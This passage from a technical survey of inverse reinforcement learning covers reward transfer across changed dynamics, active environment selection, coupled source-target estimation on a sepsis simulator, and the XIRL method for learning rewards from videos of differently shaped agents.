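where D is the greatest possible distance between two rewards in the class the learner considers, and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the source and target environments. This angle is small whenever the two sets of transition probabilities are close. Perfect demonstrations remove the term with ε̂ but not the one with D, so some loss may remain however much data the learner collects. For two demonstrators the learner wants a large angle between the source environments, whereas for one it wants a small angle between source and target.

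The constants in these bounds are enormous. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound for two demonstrators grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and it also grows as the demonstrators become less random. For the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the factor multiplying ε̂ exceeds 10¹⁸ even before the division by sin²(θ₂/2). Using a bonus based on Tsallis entropy instead reduces the factor to about 2 × 10¹². The number of demonstrations that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs grows like 1/ε̂², so neither bound gives a useful guarantee for a realistic amount of data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe these as worst-case bounds and leave open whether they can be improved. The theorems are more useful for choosing environments than for calculating how many demonstrations to collect.

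A test in a windy grid world supports using them this way. With probability β, the wind pushed the agent one step further after its move. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied β from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations per demonstrator from 1,000 to 1,000,000. They then trained policies on the learned reward in a grid with a south wind and in a windless grid where each action had the effect that a different action had before.

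Stronger wind increased the second principal angle between the source environments, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and reduced the loss in both new environments. The experiment confirms the direction of the effect, but only in a small grid with known dynamics and far more demonstrations than a person would usually supply.

### How the positive and negative results fit together

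Skalse and Abate conclude that robust transfer is impossible to guarantee, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour guarantee it. Both are right, because they make different assumptions:

| Result | Demonstrators | What the learner knows | Reward may depend on | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate | One | Exact policy | State, action and next state, with no limit on size | No guarantee after any change in dynamics |
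| Rolland and colleagues | Two or more | Exact policies | State and action | Exact in every environment if the rank condition holds |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | Two | Approximate policies | State and action, within a bounded class | Small loss in every environment if ε̂ is small enough for the angle |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour | One | Approximate policy | State and action, within a bounded class | Small loss in similar environments |

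The limit on the size of rewards explains most of the disagreement about similar environments. On the floor where the agent slips once in a hundred moves, varying the reward for the diagonals between −1 and 1 changes an action's average reward by at most 0.02. Rewards that fit can still lead to different moves on a dry floor, but only if the true reward for going straight is tiny, and then a wrong turn loses very little reward. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the overall size of a reward, so it counts this mistake as much as any other.

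Restricting the reward to states and actions is a more substantial assumption, because it requires the reward for an action to stay the same when the action's consequences change. This is reasonable for the effort of pressing a pedal or the pleasure of being in a certain place, but wrong if the demonstrator cares about a particular transition, such as hitting a wall at speed, unless the state also records the collision. The more the reward can depend on the next state, the more environments the learner is likely to need.

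All the positive results also assume that the demonstrators share one reward and choose actions as the model describes. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow this idealised model. They suggest observing one person whose environment changes, which would at least make a shared reward more plausible than it is between two people.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Sometimes demonstrations are available from only one environment, but a policy is still needed for a new one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat this as a decision under uncertainty and compare three approaches. Most IRL methods use any reward that fits the demonstrations, without knowing whether it is the right one. A robust method chooses the policy that minimises the greatest possible loss over all the fitting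 rewards within some bounds. A third approach minimises the average loss.

In the three-state world with its exits swapped, suppose the only candidates are the true reward and the reward of 9 for taking L. Picking one of them loses either nothing or 9. The robust choice is to take each of the two actions with probability 1/2, which loses 4.5 on average under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli object that robust policies can be too cautious and are generally hard to compute.

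Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average, partly because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average loss is the one that is optimal for the average reward, or *centroid*. The centroid depends on how much weight each reward gets. Even treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some demonstrator policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They therefore choose weights that treat all policies equally in the source environment, though this balance may not hold in the new one.

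With these weights, the centroid for an entropy-regularised demonstrator who can reach every state is, after rescaling,

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

The centroid is Cao and colleagues' formula with v set to zero, because the weights are symmetric, so every possible v is balanced by its opposite and the shaping terms cancel. The learner can estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for the action she took in each state she visited and 0 for the other actions there.

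But log π(a | s) is also the advantage, which AIRL is designed to avoid because the advantage still favours L after the exits are swapped and so does worse than the coin toss.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency in a 10 by 10 grid where, after the change, the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction. The new policies repeated the demonstrator's actions as much as possible in the states she had visited. That is sensible if she cared about the actions themselves, but if she wanted to reach a place on the right, repeating her actions takes the agent left. Averaging the rewards that fit the demonstrations gives the learner a principled way to act under uncertainty, but it adds no information about whether she cared about the actions or the destination.

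## Transfer from few demonstrations: choosing environments and estimating jointly

A second environment can resolve ambiguity about the reward that remains after the first, but the rank condition does not specify how many demonstrations the learner will need, and a skilled person's time is expensive. Two papers from 2026 propose ways to learn more from a few demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in which the demonstrator acts. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues take the environments as given and change how the learner combines its data.

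### Looking for environments that expose a wrong reward

Choosing environments makes sense when changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration. A robotics lab can easily alter an object's mass or friction, and a driving simulator can change the road conditions, but every demonstration needs a skilled operator.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an early version of the problem, in which an experimenter has a restricted set of environments and can run only a few experiments. Amin and colleagues' binary search relies on the freedom to set any task, but they also studied a learner that cannot choose its tasks. For each task, this learner proposes a policy, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy falls short by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid containing every reward that is still possible,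 bases its policy on the reward at the ellipsoid's centre, and shrinks the ellipsoid after each mistake. With d unknown reward weights, it makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. It may never identify the reward, because an adversary can keep setting the same task, but in that case it also stops making mistakes.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick the environment where it expects its current knowledge to serve it worst. It looks for the dynamics P that achieve

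max over P of min over π of E_R[ V*(R, P) − V(π, R, P) ]

where R is drawn from the learner's current beliefs about the reward, V* is the best possible value and V(π, R, P) is the value of policy π. If all the plausible rewards call for the same behaviour in some environment, one policy does well under all of them and the expression is zero, so a demonstration there would be wasted. The rule favours environments where plausible rewards call for conflicting behaviour and a wrong guess is costly.

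They first tried this in a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could move the obstacles and saw two trajectories in each layout. After three layouts, it had located all the goals and nearly all the lava. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner could learn nothing about the other two from her behaviour. With three randomly generated mazes, the learner also missed some goals.

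For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues combined the rule with AIRL. All environments share the state reward g, but each has its own potential h because the shaping that h accounts for depends on the dynamics. The learner also fits a separate reward to each environment's demonstrations and uses the spread of these rewards as a measure of its uncertainty.

The tests used 50 demonstrations. The learner chose five environments from a list of 20, or ten in the maze, and the researchers then trained new policies in ten environments that were not on the list. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the demonstrator:

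| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, environments chosen by the rule | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Using several environments worked better than using one for all three robots. The selection rule added a clear benefit only in the maze and for the swimmer, and a learned reward was hardly necessary for the swimmer because the cloned policy worked under every change to gravity and body shape. More data from a single environment did not make up for a lack of variety, since extra demonstrations from the original maze did little for AIRL.

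The rule also requires a lot of computation. Before each choice, the learner has to train a policy for every candidate reward in every environment it is considering, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of rounds. The rule comes with no guarantee about how many demonstrations are enough.

### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues, who include two of the three researchers behind environment design, developed a cheaper rule that does have a guarantee. They assume a reward w · φ(s, a) with known features, and an entropy-regularised demonstrator whose degree of randomness is also known. The learner minimises

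L(w) = Σᵢ [ Vᵢ(w) − w · φ̂ᵢ ]

where Vᵢ(w) is the best value obtainable in the environment used in round i, including the bonus for randomness, and φ̂ᵢ is the average feature total in that round's demonstrations. With deterministic dynamics, this is essentially ELIRL's maximum-entropy loss. Villin and colleagues use the loss's matrix of second derivatives, its *curvature*, to decide where to collect the next demonstration.

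Suppose a driver can take a motorway or a back street, and the motorway is worth δ more to her. If the bonus for randomness has a weight of 1 and she takes the motorway with probability p, the curvature with respect to δ is p(1 − p). When she likes both roads equally, the curvature is 0.25, and a small change in δ would visibly shift her choices. When she takes the motorway 99% of the time, it is about 0.01, and the learner needs roughly 25 times as many choices to estimate δ equally well. If the back street is closed, the curvature is zero and the learner can't infer anything about δ from her driving.

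To compare environments, the learner adds up the curvature matrices from all its rounds so far. Call the sum H, and let H_P be the curvature matrix of a candidate environment P. The *information gain* of P is the largest eigenvalue of

H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2)

The information gain is large when behaviour in P depends strongly on some aspect of the reward that the learner knows little about. For the same reason, a policy trained for P on the current reward could perform badly there. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has enough data, the loss in P is at most the information gain multiplied by a factor that is the same for every environment. By choosing the environment with the largest gain, the learner therefore also chooses the one with the highest bound on its loss.

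In an example with ten road layouts, nine let the driver choose between the motorway and the back street, and the tenth between the back street and a riverside road. After one demonstration in each layout, the information gain is 1/9 for each of the first nine and 1 for the tenth, because the learner has observed the first choice nine times and the second only once. It therefore picks the tenth layout until it has observed both choices equally often. After 100 demonstrations, it has seen each choice 50 times. A *round-robin* learner, which takes the layouts in turn, would have seen the first choice 90 times and the second 10 times.

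### The warm-up, the error rate and the remaining bias

The gains in this example happen not to depend on the driver's preferences. They usually do when environments reveal overlapping aspects of the reward, so a bad early estimate could lead the learner to choose the wrong environments. Villin and colleagues therefore start with a *warm-up*. Before the learner begins to choose, it cycles through all the environments until it has enough information about every aspect of the reward that any of them can reveal.

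If the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds, the loss in every available environment is at most of the order of

d⋆d / N

apart from logarithmic factors. N is the number of demonstrations and d is the number of independent directions in which the environments can, between them, reveal the reward. The effective dimension d⋆ is larger when chance in the environment makes the demonstrations noisier. Halving this bound takes about twice as many demonstrations, whereas Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier guarantee required about four times as many.

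The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. The corresponding bound for round-robin has the number of environments in place of d. The road example has ten layouts but only two comparisons to learn, so the bound is five times lower with active selection, which is also the ratio between 50 and 10 observations of the riverside choice.

For an environment outside the available set, the bound has an extra term that does not shrink with N. If a toll bridge is closed in all ten layouts, the demonstrations cannot show what the driver thinks of tolls, so a policy for a city with an open bridge may get this wrong. The extra term depends on how large the reward is allowed to be and on how much behaviour in the new environment relies on reward directions that the available environments do not reveal. Only a better set of environments can reduce this term.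 A mistaken assumption about the demonstrator's randomness adds another error that does not shrink with N, and this error grows with the square of the mismatch.

### Random environments and blocked mazes

Villin and colleagues tested the method on decision processes with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten deterministic environments and 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each. In "uniformly diverse" sets, the ten environments differed from one another by similar amounts, as measured by principal angles. In "arbitrarily diverse" sets, some were much more isolated than others. The researchers then trained policies on the learned reward in 1,000 unseen environments with random transitions and recorded the worst loss, here multiplied by 100:

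| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection only | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active selection | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Actively choosing environments made little difference in the uniformly diverse sets, where the active learner's choices closely resembled round-robin. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, the learner concentrated on the most isolated environment and on environments whose rewards transferred well to the others, and its worst loss was about a third lower than round-robin's.

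The last two rows challenge the usual argument for IRL, because a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator. A likely reason is that a clone keeps behaving much as the demonstrator did, whatever those actions now lead to, while retraining on the learned reward can steer a policy towards errors that the source demonstrations could not reveal. Learning a reward did better than copying only when the demonstrations came from several environments.

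The losses are small in absolute terms. If the researchers scaled each reward to the maximum length they allowed, an agent acting at random would collect about 8.7 per episode. The largest loss in the table, 0.24, is less than 3% of that.

Active selection did best without the warm-up that its guarantee requires. On the arbitrarily diverse training sets, spending a third of the rounds on the warm-up raised the worst loss by about 15%, and spending all of them on it, which amounts to round-robin, roughly tripled the loss. Villin and colleagues call their warm-up conservative. With the experiment's settings, their condition requires more than ten million warm-up rounds, but the whole experiment had 100, so the guarantee doesn't cover active selection as tested, with or without the warm-up. The evidence for the selection rule at this scale is experimental, because the theory gives no reason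 to expect active selection to beat round-robin with ten environments unless they reveal fewer than ten directions of a reward with 100 unknown values.

That evidence is stronger in the mazes. Each set contained 100 layouts of a 7 by 7 grid, with three goals whose values the learner had to discover. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60.

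In roughly a third of the mazes, walls cut off every goal, and the active learner often chose these. When an entropy-regularised demonstrator can't reach a goal, she wanders at random, which shows that none of the cells she can reach is worth more than the others. Under this model of behaviour, a blocked maze is an efficient way to rule out a large part of the grid, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes give no information. This might not work with people. Someone who sees that she can't reach the goal might stand still, and the learner would conclude that she likes that spot.

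Sometimes the demonstrator is available for only one session, so the researchers have to prepare all the environments beforehand. Villin and colleagues also tried choosing the whole sequence in advance, using the curvature for a demonstrator who acts at random. This worked almost as well in the random decision processes, with a worst loss of 13.54 on the arbitrarily diverse sets under the same selection criterion. In the mazes, it did worse than round-robin, presumably because a person's path depends so much on where the goals are.

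### Fitting the source reward and the target values together

Sometimes researchers can't change the environment. For example, one hospital's records show how its doctors treated patients, while a second hospital may have plenty of data on how its patients respond to treatment but no expert decisions worth copying. Hao and colleagues study this case, where the learner has demonstrations from the source environment and records of states, actions and next states, but not rewards, from the target. The learner doesn't know the dynamics of either environment and has to estimate them from this data.

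They resolve the ambiguity in the reward by assuming that the learner already knows, for every state, the average reward under some reference rule for choosing actions. In the simplest version, the learner knows the reward for one action, such as giving no treatment. One known value per state is exactly enough to determine the n values that a single demonstrator leaves open. If the assumed values are wrong, the transferred reward will be wrong however good the estimation is.

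The remaining problem is statistical. The obvious procedure, which Hao and colleagues call *modular*, estimates the source reward first and then treats that estimate as known when computing values in the target, so any error in the first stage carries into the second. Their *coupled* method fits both stages at once.

Let q₁ be the function from which the learner computes the source reward, and q₂ its estimate of the action values in the target. Each should satisfy an equation. Write b₁(q₁) for the amount by which q₁ fails to satisfy the source equation, and b₂(q₁, q₂) for the amount by which q₂ fails to satisfy the target equation, given the reward computed from q₁. Close to the right answer, solving the two together is equivalent to solving

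b₂(q₁, q₂) + C b₁(q₁) = 0

where C converts a failure in the source equation into the correction that the reward needs. The modular method solves b₂ = 0 alone.

With single numbers in place of functions, suppose the source equation is q₁ = 3 + 0.5q₁, whose solution is 6, and the target reward is q₁. If the fitting stops early at q₁ = 5, the modular method uses a reward that is 1 too low. The right side of the source equation then exceeds the left by 3 + 0.5 × 5 − 5 = 0.5, and dividing this by 1 − 0.5 gives the missing 1. Adding it back corrects the reward without refitting q₁. This also works if the fitting stops at 4 or 7.

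The error cancels completely in this example and to first order in the full problem, where a 10% error in the source fit changes the target values by closer to 1% than to 10%. Solving the two equations jointly makes the correction, so the learner does not have to calculate C.

If the learner has misjudged how the source environment responds to actions, both methods still get the reward wrong in the same way. Errors in the estimate of the demonstrator's policy also remain, although Hao and colleagues derive a further correction for them. The coupled method also solves a larger problem, so it is not guaranteed to do better on every data set. For both methods, the proven bound on lost reward shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

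### Better values, nearly the same treatment

Hao and colleagues tested the two methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states. At each of 20 steps, the learner decides separately whether to give antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure, so there are eight possible actions. The expert was a program. The target environment had slightly different transition probabilities, a higher discount factor and a different weight on the bonus for randomness.

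The learner had 25,000 target episodes and between 2,500 and 12,500 source episodes. Even 2,500 demonstrations are few only by comparison with the target data. The coupled method helped most at that end of the range, where the results, averaged over 100 runs, were:

| Weight on randomness in the target | Value error, modular | Value error, coupled | Lost reward, modular | Lost reward, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
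| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

In the first row, coupling removed 92% of the error in the estimated values but less than 2% of the lost reward. The value error is a mean square, so the typical error fell by a smaller proportion, from about 9.1 to 2.6.

The two measures diverge because a policy depends only on how the actions in a state compare. If the learner overestimates the value of all eight treatments by the same amount, it still picks the right one. Hao and colleagues split the value error into a part due to misjudging the chosen actions and a part due to choosing different actions from the optimal policy. The first part was 82.74 for the modular method and 6.72 for the coupled one, while the second was about 0.016 for both. The modular method therefore chose treatments about as good as the coupled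 method's, but its estimates of their value were much less accurate.

Coupling is therefore much more useful to a hospital deciding whether a learned policy is good enough to adopt than to one that has already decided to use it. Most of the remaining loss of 0.168 must come from something that coupling does not correct, such as errors in the estimated dynamics.

The headline figure also gives every patient state equal weight, whether rare or common. When Hao and colleagues weighted states and actions by how often they occurred in the target data, the error in the action values fell from 5.41 to 3.17, so much of the larger improvement in the headline figure probably comes from states and actions that the data seldom cover. The experiment also doesn't show how much a more exact source fit would have helped the modular method. The source equation is linear and has only 1,024 unknowns here, so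 one could try to solve it directly wherever the data allow. If that left no error in the source fit, coupling would have no source error to cancel.

A method can perform well in the target and still learn a poor reward. Hao and colleagues also started from the modular solution and corrected both stages jointly. This version matched the fully coupled method's lost reward and had a slightly lower value error, 6.42. But its error in the reward itself was 18.62, compared with 5.63 for the modular method and 4.76 for the fully coupled one. The learner computes each action's reward relative to no treatment, so a mistake about no treatment spreads to all the other actions. The fully coupled method's reward also got worse when the researchers removed a penalty on the size of q₁, although the method still performed well in the target. Anyone reusing the reward in a third hospital would have to check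 the reward itself as well as the policy it produced in the second.

Both studies use small, finite state spaces. Villin and colleagues assume a linear reward, which doesn't restrict the rewards they can represent in their experiments because every state-action pair has its own feature. But with such features, the learned reward gives no information about states the learner hasn't encountered. Larger problems would need features shared across states, which neither study tests. Both studies also require the source and target to have the same states and actions, so neither method can be applied directly when the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies.

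## XIRL: a reward learned from videos of differently shaped agents

A learner with a different body may be unable to perform the demonstrator's actions, whereas a change in dynamics alone only alters the effects of those actions. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand can scoop up all five at once, while a robot with a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them one at a time. The robot then passes through states that the person never visits, such as two pens in the cup and three on the table.

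Cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning (XIRL) learns a reward from videos of several differently shaped agents doing the same task. An agent with another shape can then train on that reward by trial and error.

### Different actions, different speeds and no record of either

The body also affects the pace of a demonstration. Zakka and colleagues filmed people moving five pens into one cup and then into another, using their hands and a variety of tools. A hand with all five fingers free took 10.8 seconds on average, and a set of clamps took 38.1. After ten seconds, the hand has almost finished and the clamps are about a quarter of the way through, so a learner that pairs frames by elapsed time will match different stages of the task.

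Most IRL methods need the demonstrator's actions, which a video doesn't record. Inferring the actions of a human hand wouldn't solve this, because they would be muscle movements that the robot can't perform. But a hand and a gripper can have the same effect on the pens, and a camera can record that effect, so XIRL computes its reward from images.

### Earlier rewards from video

Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, had already taught a real robot to open a door using videos of a person doing it by hand. They used features from a neural network trained to classify photographs. They started from a drastically simplified form of maximum-entropy IRL that treats every feature at every moment as an independent Gaussian variable and uses the log of its probability as the reward. They warned against simply rewarding similarity to one picture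 of the finished task, because the learner can't tell which parts of the picture matter and might try to reproduce a shadow on the door instead of opening it.

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained the features themselves. Their network turns each image into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers. Training pulls together the embeddings of two views filmed at the same moment and pushes apart those of frames from slightly different moments, so the embedding has to capture what changes over time, such as the level of liquid in a cup. At each time step, the robot's reward depended on how close the embedding of its current image was to that of the frame at the same time step in a human video. After ten rounds of ten attempts, a real robot arm could reliably pour beads into a cup. But because the reward compares matching time steps, it penalises a robot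 that does everything correctly at half the speed.

*Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Devin and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar assumption about timing. Two simulated robots first learn the same practice task. The method then pairs their states, by time step in the simplest version, and trains the embeddings in each pair to match. One robot can then learn a new skill by following the other's embeddings. Another version, for robots that work at different speeds, stretches one recording to fit the other.

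Another approach ignores timing and rewards the robot only for finishing the task. In *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position*, Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to recognise images of a plug inserted in its socket and rewarded a real robot when the classifier was confident. Such a reward gives the robot almost no guidance until it succeeds, so they also supplied demonstrations that included the actions taken. Sometimes the robot found positions that fooled the classifier, so they required two separately trained classifiers to agree.

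In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) placed checkpoints along a single video of a person playing an Atari game and rewarded their agent for reaching them in roughly the right order, at any speed. The agent scored above human level on three games with rare rewards. But it controlled the same on-screen character as the player in the video, so the body did not change.

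Aytar and colleagues used a test called *cycle-consistency* to choose between embeddings. They took a frame from one video, found the frame with the nearest embedding in a second video, then found the frame in the first video whose embedding was nearest to that one. If this final frame was within one frame of the original, the two videos matched at that point. In their best embedding, 44.2% of frames passed.

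### Training on the round trip

A nearest neighbour changes in sudden jumps as the embeddings move, so gradient descent can't improve the test score directly. *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (Dwibedi, Aytar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the nearest neighbour with a weighted average, so that a network could be trained on the round trip. XIRL uses a version of its loss.

Let video A have embeddings u₁, u₂, … and video B have v₁, v₂, …. Starting from frame t of A, the learner computes a *soft* nearest neighbour in B, an average of all B's embeddings that gives most weight to the closest:

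ṽ = Σₖ αₖ vₖ, with αₖ = exp(−‖u_t − vₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖u_t − vⱼ‖²)

It then returns to A, computing the probability of landing on each frame:

βₖ = exp(−‖ṽ − uₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖ṽ − uⱼ‖²)

The expected frame number on return is μ = Σₖ k βₖ, and the loss is (μ − t)².

Suppose A has three frames with embeddings 0, 1 and 2, and B has two with embeddings 0 and 2. A's first frame is at distance 0 from B's first and 2 from B's second, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to e⁻⁴, or about 0.982 and 0.018. The soft neighbour is 0.018 × 2, or 0.036. The return trip then looks like this:

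| Frame of A | Embedding | Squared distance from 0.036 | Probability of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.706 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.929 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.857 | 0.015 |

The expected frame number is 0.706 × 1 + 0.279 × 2 + 0.015 × 3, or about 1.31. The trip started at frame 1, so the loss is 0.31², or about 0.095. By symmetry, A's last frame has the same loss.

B has no frame like A's middle frame. The soft neighbour of that frame is halfway between B's two frames, at 1, and the expected return is exactly frame 2, so the loss is zero. This is useful when a fast agent skips a stage that a slow one passes through.

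The average loss over A's three frames is 0.064. If the network gave every image the same embedding, every trip would return to frame 2 on average, and the average loss would rise to 0.67. The loss itself therefore discourages this trivial solution, whereas Gupta and colleagues' method needs a second set of networks, trained to reconstruct the original states, to do this. The easiest way to reduce the loss below 0.064 is to spread the embeddings out. Multiplying them all by three brings it close to zero.

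Training repeats this for frames from pairs of videos drawn from all the bodies. Nobody has to label which agent appears in a video or which frames correspond. XIRL measures frame numbers relative to the length of the video and leaves out the term Dwibedi and colleagues used to penalise return probabilities spread over many frames.

The order of frames matters for a reward, but the loss doesn't depend on the order of B's frames, since the soft neighbour is a sum over all of them. Playing B backwards would not change A's losses, so in principle the network could match one agent's starting frames with another's final ones. Presumably this seldom happens because a single network processes all the images, and three blocks in the target zone look much the same whichever agent put them there. Zakka and colleagues monitored the matching with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if matched frames come in the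 same order in both videos and −1 if the order is reversed.

The loss also doesn't require embeddings to get steadily closer to the final one. If A and B both had embeddings 5, 20 and 0, nearly every trip would return to the right frame, yet the middle frame would be farther from the end than the first. Zakka and colleagues plotted the embeddings of four short-stick videos in two dimensions and found that distance from the goal followed progress well. This type of plot can distort distances, though, and using the distances to train policies gives better evidence.

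### From embeddings to a reward

Once the network φ is trained, XIRL averages the embeddings of the last frames of all N videos to get a *goal embedding*, g:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(last frame of video i)

The reward for a state is the negative squared distance between the embedding of its image and the goal:

r(s) = −(1/κ) ‖φ(s) − g‖²

The constant κ is the average distance from a video's first frame to the goal, and it keeps rewards in a convenient range for reinforcement learning. In the example, both videos end at an embedding of 2, so g is 2, and κ is also 2. The rewards for A's three frames are −2, −0.5 and 0.

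This reward doesn't depend on the time step and isn't tied to matching any particular video, so a slow agent can earn it as well as a fast one. Like the part of AIRL's reward that the learner keeps, it depends on the state and not on the action. It is fixed before any policy starts training, so every XIRL result comes from training a new policy on a finished reward, a test that rewards from adversarial IRL often fail.

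But treating progress as a reward can change which policy is best. Suppose the reward starts at −1 per step and an episode lasts 100 steps. One policy earns −1 for 20 steps, then gets most of the way through the task and stays at −0.2. Another earns −1 for 50 steps, then finishes the task and stays at 0. Without discounting, the first policy totals −36 and the second −50, so the policy that never finishes scores higher. Potential shaping avoids this because it rewards only changes in progress, but it has to be added to a true reward. Zakka and colleagues mention that their reward can be combined with a simple success signal, where one is available.

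Since the reward is never positive, an agent that could end an episode early might also learn to do so instead of completing the task. XIRL's main experiments prevent this by giving each body a fixed number of steps.

### Four bodies and one sweeping task

For those experiments, Zakka and colleagues built X-MAGICAL, which extends an existing benchmark by changing the robot. In the original, *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) created a flat simulated world in which a robot pushes coloured shapes around. They took demonstrations in one arrangement and tested the learner in others, changing the layout, colours or friction, but always with the same robot.

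The task is to sweep three blocks into a zone at the top of the workspace. The blocks and the agent start in random positions. Three of the agents are sticks of different lengths, and the fourth is a round body with two arms that open and close. A long stick can push all three blocks in one sweep, while the short stick and the gripper often have to go back for each one:

| Body | Actions | Mean length of demonstration (frames) | Steps of policy training |
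|---|---|---|---|
| Long stick | Move, turn | 48.0 | 75,000 |
| Medium stick | Move, turn | 59.9 | 225,000 |
| Short stick | Move, turn | 81.7 | 500,000 |
| Gripper | Move, turn, grip | 110.8 | 500,000 |

To produce the demonstrations, Zakka and colleagues trained a policy for each body on the true reward, which is the fraction of blocks in the zone. They recorded each policy until they had 1,000 successful videos per body, discarding the failures.

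When a new agent trained on the learned reward, the reward was computed from images, while the policy received the exact positions of the agent and blocks. This is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the reward, but it makes control much easier than it would be for a robot with only a camera.

The sticks differ less than they appear to in their videos, because they have the same actions and state description. Replacing one with another changes only the agent's dynamics and appearance. The gripper is the best test of a change of embodiment because it is the only body with an action that the others lack. Its policy was also somewhat short of time, since each episode had 100 steps, fewer than the average length of the gripper's demonstrations.

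### Familiar and unfamiliar bodies

Zakka and colleagues began with the easier case, in which the videos showed the same body that would later train on the reward. They compared XIRL with four other rewards from images:

- *ImageNet features* used a network trained to classify photographs, with no further training on the videos.
- *Goal classifier* used the estimated probability that an image was the final frame of a demonstration.
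- *Invariant feature spaces* paired frames by time, as in the simplest version of Gupta and colleagues' method.
- *Time-contrastive networks* learned from a single camera, pulling together frames that were close in time and pushing apart frames that were not.

XIRL's policies learned fastest. Zakka and Zeng (2022) report in *Robot See, Robot Do*, Google's account of the work, that for the short stick and the gripper, XIRL needed roughly a quarter to half as much practice as some of the baselines.

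In the main test, the researchers trained the network on videos of three bodies and then used its reward to train the fourth, which the network had never seen. They did this for each body in turn, with five training runs per method. XIRL again learned faster than time-contrastive networks, invariant feature spaces and the goal classifier. This result held for the gripper, whose reward came entirely from videos of sticks. The comparison didn't include ImageNet features.

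This is good evidence that the learned reward depends more on the blocks than on the agent. Zakka and Zeng also write that more variety among the bodies makes the reward more robust. That is plausible, but the held-out tests always trained on three bodies, so they don't measure the effect of adding more.

XIRL's policies also learned at least as fast as policies trained on the true reward, for both familiar and unfamiliar bodies. The true reward served as a ceiling in earlier experiments, but here it stays at zero until a block enters the zone, so an untrained agent has to get one there by luck. The learned reward can rise as the blocks get closer, which makes it easier to learn from but not necessarily a more accurate description of the task.

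All of the baselines are simplified or adapted versions of the original systems. Pairing frames by time is bound to work badly for agents whose speeds differ by a factor of two, and Zakka and colleagues didn't try Gupta and colleagues' version for different speeds. Vecerik and colleagues had trained their classifier on failed attempts, which X-MAGICAL's videos don't include. In Sermanet and colleagues' pouring experiment, the single-camera version of time-contrastive networks failed on the real robot, and only the version with several cameras succeeded. The comparison is reasonable for a collection of ordinary, successful videos, but it doesn't show that XIRL would beat the original systems with the data they were designed for.

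Another experiment used SimCLR, a general method that trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. It did poorly when trained on the sweeping videos, but training it on ordinary photographs gave much better results for the long stick, though not for the medium one. An agent whose body makes the task easy can apparently learn from a fairly crude reward, so the results for the short stick and the gripper are more informative than those for the long stick.

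### From human hands to a simulated arm

Zakka and colleagues also tested XIRL on a larger difference between bodies. They learned a reward from videos of people pushing a puck by hand, then used it to train a simulated Sawyer, a robot arm with a single gripper, to push a puck to a target.

The videos came from *Reinforcement Learning with Videos* (2020), for which Schmeckpeper, Rybkin and colleagues recorded 198 clips, 806 seconds in total, of two people's hands against four backgrounds. Their method, RLV, adds the human videos to the robot's experience, estimates which robot action would have produced each step, and assigns a large reward to the last frame instead of learning a reward function. The robot also receives the true reward, which is 1 when the puck is within three centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise.

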